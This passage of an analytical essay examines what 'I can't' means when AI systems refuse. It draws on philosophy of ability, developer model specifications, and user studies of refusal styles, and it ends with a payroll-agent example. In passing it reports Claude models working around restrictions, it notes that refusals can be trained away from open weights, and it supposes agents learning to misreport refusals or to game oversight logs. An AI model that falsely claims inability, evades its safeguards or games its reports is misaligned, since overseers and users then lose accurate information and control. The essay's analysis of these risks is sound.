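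Roughly, an action is practically available if the person could reasonably decide on it with the goal in mind. The person must also know that it is a way of reaching the goal, at least given a suitable description of the situation.

This definition suits AI refusals well, because a model that refuses a direct request may give the same information in another form. If it would write the forbidden instructions as a character's dialogue when asked for a story, then it can provide them. "Can't" would be true only if the model also refused every such indirect request.

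The definition also allows for excuses. John declines a dinner invitation by saying "I'm not able to go; I'm going to a movie". Only his own decision prevents him from going, but Mandelkern and colleagues think he is, in a sense, telling the truth, because people should generally stick with their decisions and so dinner isn't practically available. If his friend replies, "Of course you're able to meet me − just skip the movie", she reopens the question, and her statement is also true. On this view, "I can't come on Friday" need not be false when the speaker merely has other plans.

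The definition's weak point is the phrase "practically available". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, this is itself a notion of ability, and the definition doesn't explain why the candy is available to most people but not to Lehrer. Schwarz relies on a similar restriction and says it is hard to determine how strong a fear of spiders must be before picking one up stops being an option.

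### How unlikely is impossible?

Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how available an action is to a text-producing model by how likely the model is to produce text that counts as doing it. On this measure, whether a trained refusal is a kind of inability depends on where we draw the line, and two papers from 2026 draw it in different places.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, sorts tasks by P(*q*), the probability that a model with its current parameters solves task *q*. A task is a statistical impossibility if P(*q*) is practically zero, and the model can reliably do it if P(*q*) is above a chosen threshold. The paper is about reasoning problems, but if we applied its definition to refusals, a model that practically always refuses a task would count as unable to do it.

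*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from *absent* ones, which a model can acquire only through explicit training. A model that refuses every ordinary request but complies with an unusual prompt would have a latent capability. By the other definition, the same model might be unable to do the task when asked in an ordinary way.

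A tiny probability matters more when a system answers many requests. If each request has an independent chance *p* of getting past the refusal, the chance that at least one of *n* requests does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance that a single request succeeds, is one in 10,000, a single user would reasonably conclude that the system can't do it. But the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 10,000 requests and above 99.99% after 100,000, so a company with millions of customers shouldn't treat such a refusal as an inability.

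### When "I can't" expresses character

A person with a phobia may well want to be rid of it, but people also say "I can't" about limits they would never want to lose. The standard example is Martin Luther, who reportedly refused to take back his writings, saying "I can do no other".

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), called this kind of inability *volitional necessity*. Luther was able to recant in the sense that he could have spoken the words, but he couldn't muster the will to, and he didn't want a different will. Not wanting a different will separates him from an addict who gives in to a craving while wishing it away.

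Bernard Williams, in *Moral incapacity* (1993), examined "incapacities that are themselves an expression of the moral life". Saying that someone "couldn't have done such a thing" is usually praise. Williams distinguished moral from psychological incapacity by the role of deliberation. Suppose someone offers a payroll clerk money for her colleagues' bank details. She considers the offer and finds that she can't hand them over, although the file is open on her screen.

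A skeptic would say that she can and simply won't. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) discusses this objection and two others. One is that moral incapacities might conflict, as when someone can't betray a friend and can't lie to a court. The paper answers that such incapacities hold other things being equal, but are still a kind of necessity. The other is that some people refuse without deliberating. The paper argues that deliberation only has to be possible, so the clerk could say "I can't" at once and still be expressing a moral incapacity.

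The cases differ in what would happen if the person tried and in how the person regards the obstacle:

| Why the person says "I can't" | Would trying succeed? | What prevents it? | Does the person want the obstacle gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of power | No | Missing strength, skill or means | Often |
| Phobia | Probably | Fear, whatever the reasons for acting | Often |
| Volitional necessity | Yes | A will that the person stands behind | No |
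| Moral incapacity | Yes | A conclusion that deliberation reaches or would reach | Usually not |

We can use part of this distinction without deciding whether an AI system has a will. A moral incapacity should depend on reasons, while a phobia need not. Lehrer wouldn't touch the candy even if he knew it was harmless, but the payroll clerk would hand over the bank details if her colleagues had asked her to send them to a new payroll provider.

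Some AI refusals look more like the phobia. In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 often refused to write code for Falun Gong just after planning the code in detail. A payroll agent that refuses to send a file because of a policy, but sends it once the finance director has really waived the policy, is closer to Williams's case. But training might have taught the agent to react to waivers without deliberating, so the strength of the comparison depends on how wide a range of situations someone has tested the agent in.

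### What "I" refers to in four systems

When an AI system says "I can't", both "I" and "can't" are ambiguous. "I" could refer to the *weights* (the model's parameters), the *deployed system* (the weights combined with instructions, filters and tools), or the *character* the system presents, usually a polite assistant. The same weights can produce several characters. Pythia 12B, for example, refused far more often once the prompt described a helpful assistant.

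The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin's distinction between narrow and wide abilities, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to assign abilities to the first two. *Narrow* abilities depend only on a thing's internal makeup, so exact duplicates share them. *Wide* abilities also depend on its surroundings. Two copies of the same weights have the same narrow abilities even if only one has a mail tool.

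The simplest case is a system that lacks a tool it needs. Like the tennis player who is miles from any court, it has the general ability but not the specific one. The skill is in the weights, but the deployed system has no means to use it, so the character is telling the truth when it says "I can't".

Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful output before the user sees it. The model and filter together lack the ability to produce such output for a user, but the model alone keeps its general ability. Philosophers call this *masking*. A crystal glass packed in styrofoam, for example, is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone struck it.

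The philosopher Randolph Clarke objects to describing people this way. He argues that if something would stop a person whenever they tried to act, and its presence isn't up to them, then in an ordinary sense they can't do it, whatever general capacity they have. Both descriptions fit the filtered system, since Clarke's is about the specific ability. The character may not know about the filter. It might write a complete answer while the filter sends the user a stock "I can't help with that", in which "I" doesn't refer to the character.

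A developer can leave material out of a system's training data. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success.

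On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%. A similar version without these measures, rather than the same model before they were applied, scored 90.5%. The model failed twice as often as that version (19% against 9.5%), but its score was still almost nine tenths as high and better than its predecessor's. Moonshot had deliberately kept general coding skills, which probably help a good deal with hacking. The weights therefore lack some of the ability, but clearly not all of it.

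Moonshot had a reason to change the weights themselves, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. The News International, in *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), notes that other people could strip safety filters from a downloaded model. It would be harder for them to restore knowledge that the model never acquired, since they would have to supply it.

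When developers train a model to refuse, its weights usually keep the skill, but the model becomes less likely to use it. Willer points out that someone who can't hit the bullseye isn't thereby compelled to avoid it. Likewise, in the missing-data case, a Kimi model that lacks a hacking technique may attempt the task and fail. A model with thorough refusal training is more like someone who can't help avoiding the bullseye, because its replies avoid the forbidden content whatever the user asks.

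| System | Weights | Deployed system | What the character can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mail tool | Have the skill | Can't send email | "I can't; I have no mail tool" |
| Perfect output filter | Have the skill | Can't deliver the content | "I can't get this to you", if it knows about the filter |
| Missing training data | Lack some of the skill | Can't do the tasks that need it | "I can't; I don't know how", if it recognizes the gap |
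| Refusal training | Usually have the skill | Depends on how well the refusal holds | "I won't", or "I can't" in Frankfurt's or Williams's sense |

### Two arguments about trained refusal

The case for calling a thorough refusal an inability begins with a difference between models and people. We distinguish people's abilities from their will partly because their will can change overnight while their abilities remain. In most deployed models, both the skill and the readiness to use it depend on parameters that stay the same from one conversation to the next. If no prompt can get such a model to comply, "can't" describes the deployed system accurately, because it has no separate will that might later overrule the training.

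However, the fact that training has fixed a refusal does not make it an inability, because training and input together shape everything a model does. If that made every other output impossible, a model that wrote "hello" would have been unable to write "hi", and no system would ever refuse anything it could do. A familiar argument about determinism similarly concludes that if the past and the laws of nature fix what people do, nobody is able to do anything else. Whatever its merits as a view of free will, this reasoning applied to AI would leave an overseer with no distinction between restraint and incapacity.

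It is more useful to ask how much would have to change before the model complied. Schwarz suggests that an act stops being an option for a person only when no reasonable change in what they intend would lead them to do it. By that standard, a refusal is not an inability if a polite rewording overcomes it, but it comes very close to one if the model still refuses whatever prompt a user sends.

The opposing argument relies on retraining. After training on unrelated subjects, for instance, the censored Qwen models revealed facts they had been withholding. If light retraining can get a model to do what it said it couldn't, then "can't" was false as a description of its weights before the retraining.

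One objection is that retraining changes the parameters, so the model that succeeds is a different one. Harding and Sharadin accept this but still see the success as indirect evidence about the original. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

But success after a little retraining isn't always a sign of hidden ability. A fluent Spanish speaker might learn passable Portuguese in a few weeks, even though she couldn't speak it before. Likewise, Kimi K3.1 Pro might quickly pick up hacking techniques because it already programs well.

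Both arguments can be right, because one is about the model's weights and the other is about the deployed system. The weights can contain an ability that the system can't exercise for any user, so a fact about one doesn't answer a question about the other.

### Which notion answers which question

An overseer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or how carefully to guard them, should ask about narrow ability. Someone who obtains the weights can discard the filter, add a mail tool and train away the refusals, so of the four obstacles, only the missing training data is likely to slow them down for long. The conditional analysis is a good guide for this purpose despite Lehrer's objection, because retraining may remove the "phobia".

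An overseer deciding whether a product is safe for its users should ask what the whole deployed system can do with any prompt a user could send, including prompts nobody has found yet. Schwarz's Maisy can open her safe in this sense of "can", although she doesn't know the combination. This sense is safer for judging a refusal because an attacker can try many prompts and needs only one to work.

How often a system tries matters more for predicting its ordinary behavior than either kind of ability. Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring and reporting that tendency separately from ability.

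Frankfurt's and Williams's notions matter when an overseer wants to know whether restraint will carry over to a new situation. Suppose the payroll agent has always refused to email salary data outside the company, and the IT department now gives it access to the shared folder. If its refusals depend on the reason for the policy, it should also refuse to put the data where outsiders can open it. If training has only taught it to say "I can't" to requests for email, it may copy the data there the first time someone asks.

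## What should a system say when it will not or cannot act?

The payroll agent could say which obstacle it has met instead of saying "I can't do that". OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to at least say that they are declining, though the models may withhold some reasons. Users also seem to prefer informative refusals. Courtesy, confidentiality and security are reasons to say less, but a system can usually do so without falsely claiming that it is unable to act.

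*Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), from the research institute Ai2, argues that the right reply depends on why the system can't or won't comply. A system may simply refuse an unsafe request. If it lacks an ability, it should say so, and if a request leaves out something important, it should ask or cover several possibilities.

Even GPT-4 and Claude complied with as many as 30% of requests in some categories where the request was incomplete or beyond their abilities. When Ai2 asked GPT-4 to draw a diagram of the human nervous system, it wrote a description without mentioning that it couldn't draw. Failing to disclose an inability also misleads the user. Instructing the models to decline helped most with unsafe requests and requests that treated the model as human. Results in other categories were mixed, and the models sometimes complied more often.

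### What developers ask for

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first draft in May 2024, gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. OpenAI considered "I can't help with that" a poor reply to the shopkeeper, but a good one to someone who wants to get away with shoplifting.

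OpenAI also wrote in the draft that "I won't" might sound hostile, and that "I can't" left it unclear whether the model was incapable or forbidden. It was training its models to say "can't" with little detail, but said it wasn't happy with this.

By early 2025, the Spec said that a refusal should ideally name the rule behind it without guessing at the user's motives. If an explanation would reveal privileged information, the model should say only that it can't help. It shouldn't pretend to have misunderstood or give a false reason, which would include claiming to lack a skill it has.

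In September 2025 OpenAI replaced its guidance on refusals with "safe completion", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Under this approach, a model should give whatever help it safely can instead of choosing between a full answer and a flat refusal. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The revision of October 29, 2026 makes honesty and transparency one of five core values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models should be open about what they know and don't know.

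The October revision also covers tasks that a rule blocks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that a model shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the job or acting indirectly, and that it should flag any disagreement with a decision. The payroll agent could therefore tell the manager that the policy seems mistaken, but it shouldn't ask another agent to email the file.

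Sometimes the person making the request also made the rule. Suppose a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks it to order a lava cake. According to thezvi, the model should check with the user first. If the user mentions the earlier rule and overrides it, the model should order the cake. "I can't, you told me not to" would be a bad final answer, because the user is free to change the rule.

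Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes character over rules but is specific about refusals. Claude should be a "transparent conscientious objector": it may keep its reasons to itself but must not hide that it is declining. If Claude deliberately does weak work and passes it off as its best, that counts as deception. Even when a business has given Claude confidential instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. If Claude gets stuck during a long task, it may report that it sees no way to do the task as specified. Under the constitution, this is much better than getting around a safeguard.

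Under Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, a model should fail a task it can finish only by breaking a rule, Digital Trends reports in *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Models also may not hide their reasoning from the people who review them. That would make it harder for a model to understate an ability undetected, since its reasoning would include any plan to do so. But a duty to reviewers doesn't by itself entitle the customer to an explanation, so a model could give the customer a bare refusal and leave a full account for the reviewers.

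Under Microsoft's draft, models must also weigh the risk of enabling harm against the risk of needlessly refusing a legitimate request, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026).

These documents describe what the companies want, and their models often fall short. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully reflect the October revision. Anthropic reported that same month that Claude models had worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Microsoft had not trained any model on its draft when the draft was published. Thezvi complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. For refusals, the difficult cases include those with several obstacles or a secret reason.

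### How people react to different refusals

In *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"*, Wester and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial: refusing briefly without a reason, giving a factual explanation, pointing the user to something else, and expressing an opinion. They ran one study on technical limits and another on policy restrictions. According to Li and colleagues' summary, people found the brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the informative or redirecting ones.

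In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng et al., 2025), 480 participants rated 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. They most liked partial answers, which gave general information but left out details someone could act on. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive for asking made hardly any difference.

This result supports OpenAI's move to safe completion, but a partial answer can completely hide a refusal. If a model explains in general how locks work without mentioning that it left out how to pick one, the user may think the model has nothing more to offer. Adding a sentence such as "I've left out the steps for opening one" would solve the problem, but it might also make the answer less pleasant.

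*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Pasch used a trained classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those that cited technical limits. Ethical refusals won less often than technical ones. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and fitted the request.

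People may forgive what a speaker can't control, as Weiner found with excuses about broken legs. But the two kinds of refusal also respond to different requests, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. If it explains even part of it, developers who train models on such votes should be careful. Voters usually can't check whether a technical excuse is true, so a model could win more votes by presenting its ethical refusals as technical ones. It would then learn to falsely claim inability without anyone intending it.

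People may also dislike being lectured when a system refuses on ethical grounds. *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* (Zappavigna, 2025) analyzes the language chatbots use to turn down "unsafe" requests. The chatbots apologize first but then tend to moralize, telling users what is "important" and what is "not appropriate". A reason therefore doesn't always make a refusal more considerate. "Company policy keeps salary data inside the finance department" explains a refusal just as well as a paragraph on the importance of privacy, and doesn't suggest that the manager has done something wrong.

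A reason can also be too vague to help. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarize two published works on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined because of "blocked content", without saying who had blocked it or why, and gave more detail only when questioned. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok answered readily. El Touny came to see the refusal as censorship, and a vague reply does little to counter that suspicion.

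El Touny proposes a better reply, in which Copilot would explain that the topic involves graphic violence and a continuing conflict. But this reply still ends with "I'm unable to summarize this content", which presents the refusal as an inability even though the explanation makes it clear that Copilot is following a norm.

### The case for saying less

Courtesy is the most common reason for a vague "I can't", but a system can be just as polite without claiming to be unable. It could say "I'm going to leave this one, but I can help you with the letter", which declines openly without giving a reason. However, Wester and colleagues found that people dislike unexplained refusals. Some people will also find any version of "I won't" rude from software they pay for.

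Confidential instructions are harder. Suppose the company suspects its outside accountant of fraud and tells the agent to stop sending the accountant files, without telling the payroll manager why. The agent shouldn't reveal the investigation, but it also shouldn't claim that its mail tool is broken. It could reply, "I'm not sending this file, and I can't discuss the reason."

That reply is honest, but it may give the secret away. If the agent explains every ordinary refusal, the manager will realize that something unusual is happening. Let *c* be the share of refusals that have a confidential reason, and suppose the agent always withholds those reasons. Let *q* be the share of ordinary refusals for which it also gives no reason. Then:

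P(confidential reason | no reason given) = *c* / [*c* + *q*(1 − *c*)]

Suppose one refusal in 100 has a confidential reason. If the agent explains all its other refusals (*q* = 0), an unexplained refusal always means that there is a secret. If it also withholds its reasons for 10% of ordinary refusals (*q* = 0.1), the probability that an unexplained refusal has a confidential reason falls to about 9%. The secret is much safer, but many people don't get an explanation they could have had. A company can reduce their number by withholding reasons only on certain subjects, such as all questions about outside payments.

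The security argument is that a system shouldn't advertise a dangerous ability. An attacker who reads "I could write that virus, but I won't" learns that other prompts are worth trying, but might give up after reading "I can't." A system could instead say, "I won't help with this, and I don't discuss whether I could."

A system can hide which attacks it knows about only if it declines to discuss its skill at any attack, including those it knows nothing about. If it admits ignorance about some attacks and refuses to discuss others, an attacker can infer that it knows about the others. Even then, silence offers limited protection, because an attacker could still look up the model's test results or keep trying prompts.

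A false "I can't" would discourage people slightly more than a refusal, at least until someone found a prompt that disproved it. But it would also mislead the company's own staff, customers who want to know what they are installing, and outside researchers. A developer that argues its model is safe because it lacks dangerous skills has a particularly strong interest in keeping false denials out of the evidence.

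Companies also have a less admirable reason to be vague. El Touny argues that a firm facing possible lawsuits will find it easier to say "I can't help with that" than to risk fines or damage to its reputation. If the company gives a specific reason, critics can dispute it, and the company may have to treat similar requests the same way. These are drawbacks for the company, but users benefit from being able to dispute a bad rule.

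### Five replies to the payroll manager

None of these complications arises in most office work. The manager has asked the agent to send the payroll file to the accountant, and the agent could report each of the five possible facts in a few words:

| The fact | What the agent could reply |
|---|---|
| Its account can't open the folder | "I haven't sent the file. My account was denied access to the payroll folder, and I don't know whether that's deliberate. IT should be able to tell you." |
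| It has no mail tool | "I haven't sent the file. I can open it, but I have no way to send email from here." |
| It doesn't know which file | "I haven't sent anything yet. There's a March file and an April file. Which one do you want?" |
| Policy forbids it | "I haven't sent the file. I have the means to, but company policy keeps salary data inside the finance department. The finance director can grant an exception." |
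| It has decided not to | "I haven't sent the file. I'm able to, and I know of no rule against it, but the accountant's address is new and I'd like you to confirm it first." |

Each reply begins with what happened to the file, because the manager may have a deadline. The reply about the policy also says that the agent has the means to send the file. Otherwise the manager wouldn't know whether an exception from the finance director would be enough, since the agent might also lack a mail tool.

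In the reply about the folder, the agent admits that it doesn't know why it was locked out. Someone may have forgotten to give it access, or may have blocked it on purpose. If the agent said "IT needs to fix my permissions", it would be presenting what may be a rule as a fault.

The reply that the agent itself decided not to send the file would be the most awkward for its developer. OpenAI wants its models to point out concerns but not to substitute their own judgment for the user's, and Microsoft's draft keeps models under human direction. An agent that follows either document should send the file once the manager has confirmed the address, unless a rule forbids it. If it still won't, it should say so plainly, because "I can't" would leave the manager looking for a technical fault that doesn't exist.

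### A report for the log

A reply to a busy manager has to be short and may have to leave out a confidential reason. The agent could therefore write a fuller report to a log that only its overseers can read. The following is an illustration, not an established format. It describes a morning on which three things stand between the payroll file and the accountant:

| Obstacle | Source | What would remove it | Confidence |
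|---|---|---|---|
| No mail tool | The list of tools loaded at 9:02 | IT installs one | 0.98 |
| Salary data may not leave the finance department | The company's instructions to the agent | A written exception from the finance director | 0.90 |
| The accountant's address is new | The agent's own judgment | The manager confirms the address | 0.60 |

The confidence column gives the agent's probability that each obstacle alone would stop it from sending the file. The agent is nearly certain that the missing tool would stop it, but thinks it might have sent the file to the new address anyway.

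The source shows where an overseer can check the entry, and often who has the authority to remove the obstacle. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that under the Model Spec, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users give instructions within the limits set by both. A user can therefore withdraw their own earlier instruction but can't lift a restriction that the developer doesn't let users change. If the log gave only "policy" as the source, the overseer wouldn't know whom to ask.

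The log entries could be unreliable because the agent may not know why it declined. RefusalBench showed that models can refuse a flawed question while naming the wrong flaw. A log with set columns may also lead the agent to fill them with reasons that are only plausible. If a separate filter blocked the reply, the agent may have no record of an obstacle.

The agent's information may also be out of date. IT could have installed a mail tool at 9:05, three minutes after the agent loaded its list of tools. The log can include only obstacles the agent noticed. If the agent stopped as soon as it read the policy, it may never have found out that the mail tool was missing.

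Overseers should be especially wary of the confidence figures, because models have been badly overconfident about their chances of completing software tasks. An overseer could check an entry in the practice copy of the office by removing all the obstacles, then putting back only the one the entry names to see whether the agent stops. Among many entries with a confidence of 0.90, about 90% should pass this test. If only 60% do, the overseer should treat "0.90" as roughly 0.60 for similar tasks.

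Even a well-calibrated log could get worse once people start to rely on it. If developers reward reports that look clear and reasonable, the agent may learn to write them regardless of the real obstacle. If the company lifts restrictions whenever the log names them, an agent strongly disposed to finish its tasks has an incentive to blame restrictions. The developer should keep the practice-office results out of the agent's training so that at least one check on the log stays independent of what the agent has learned to write.
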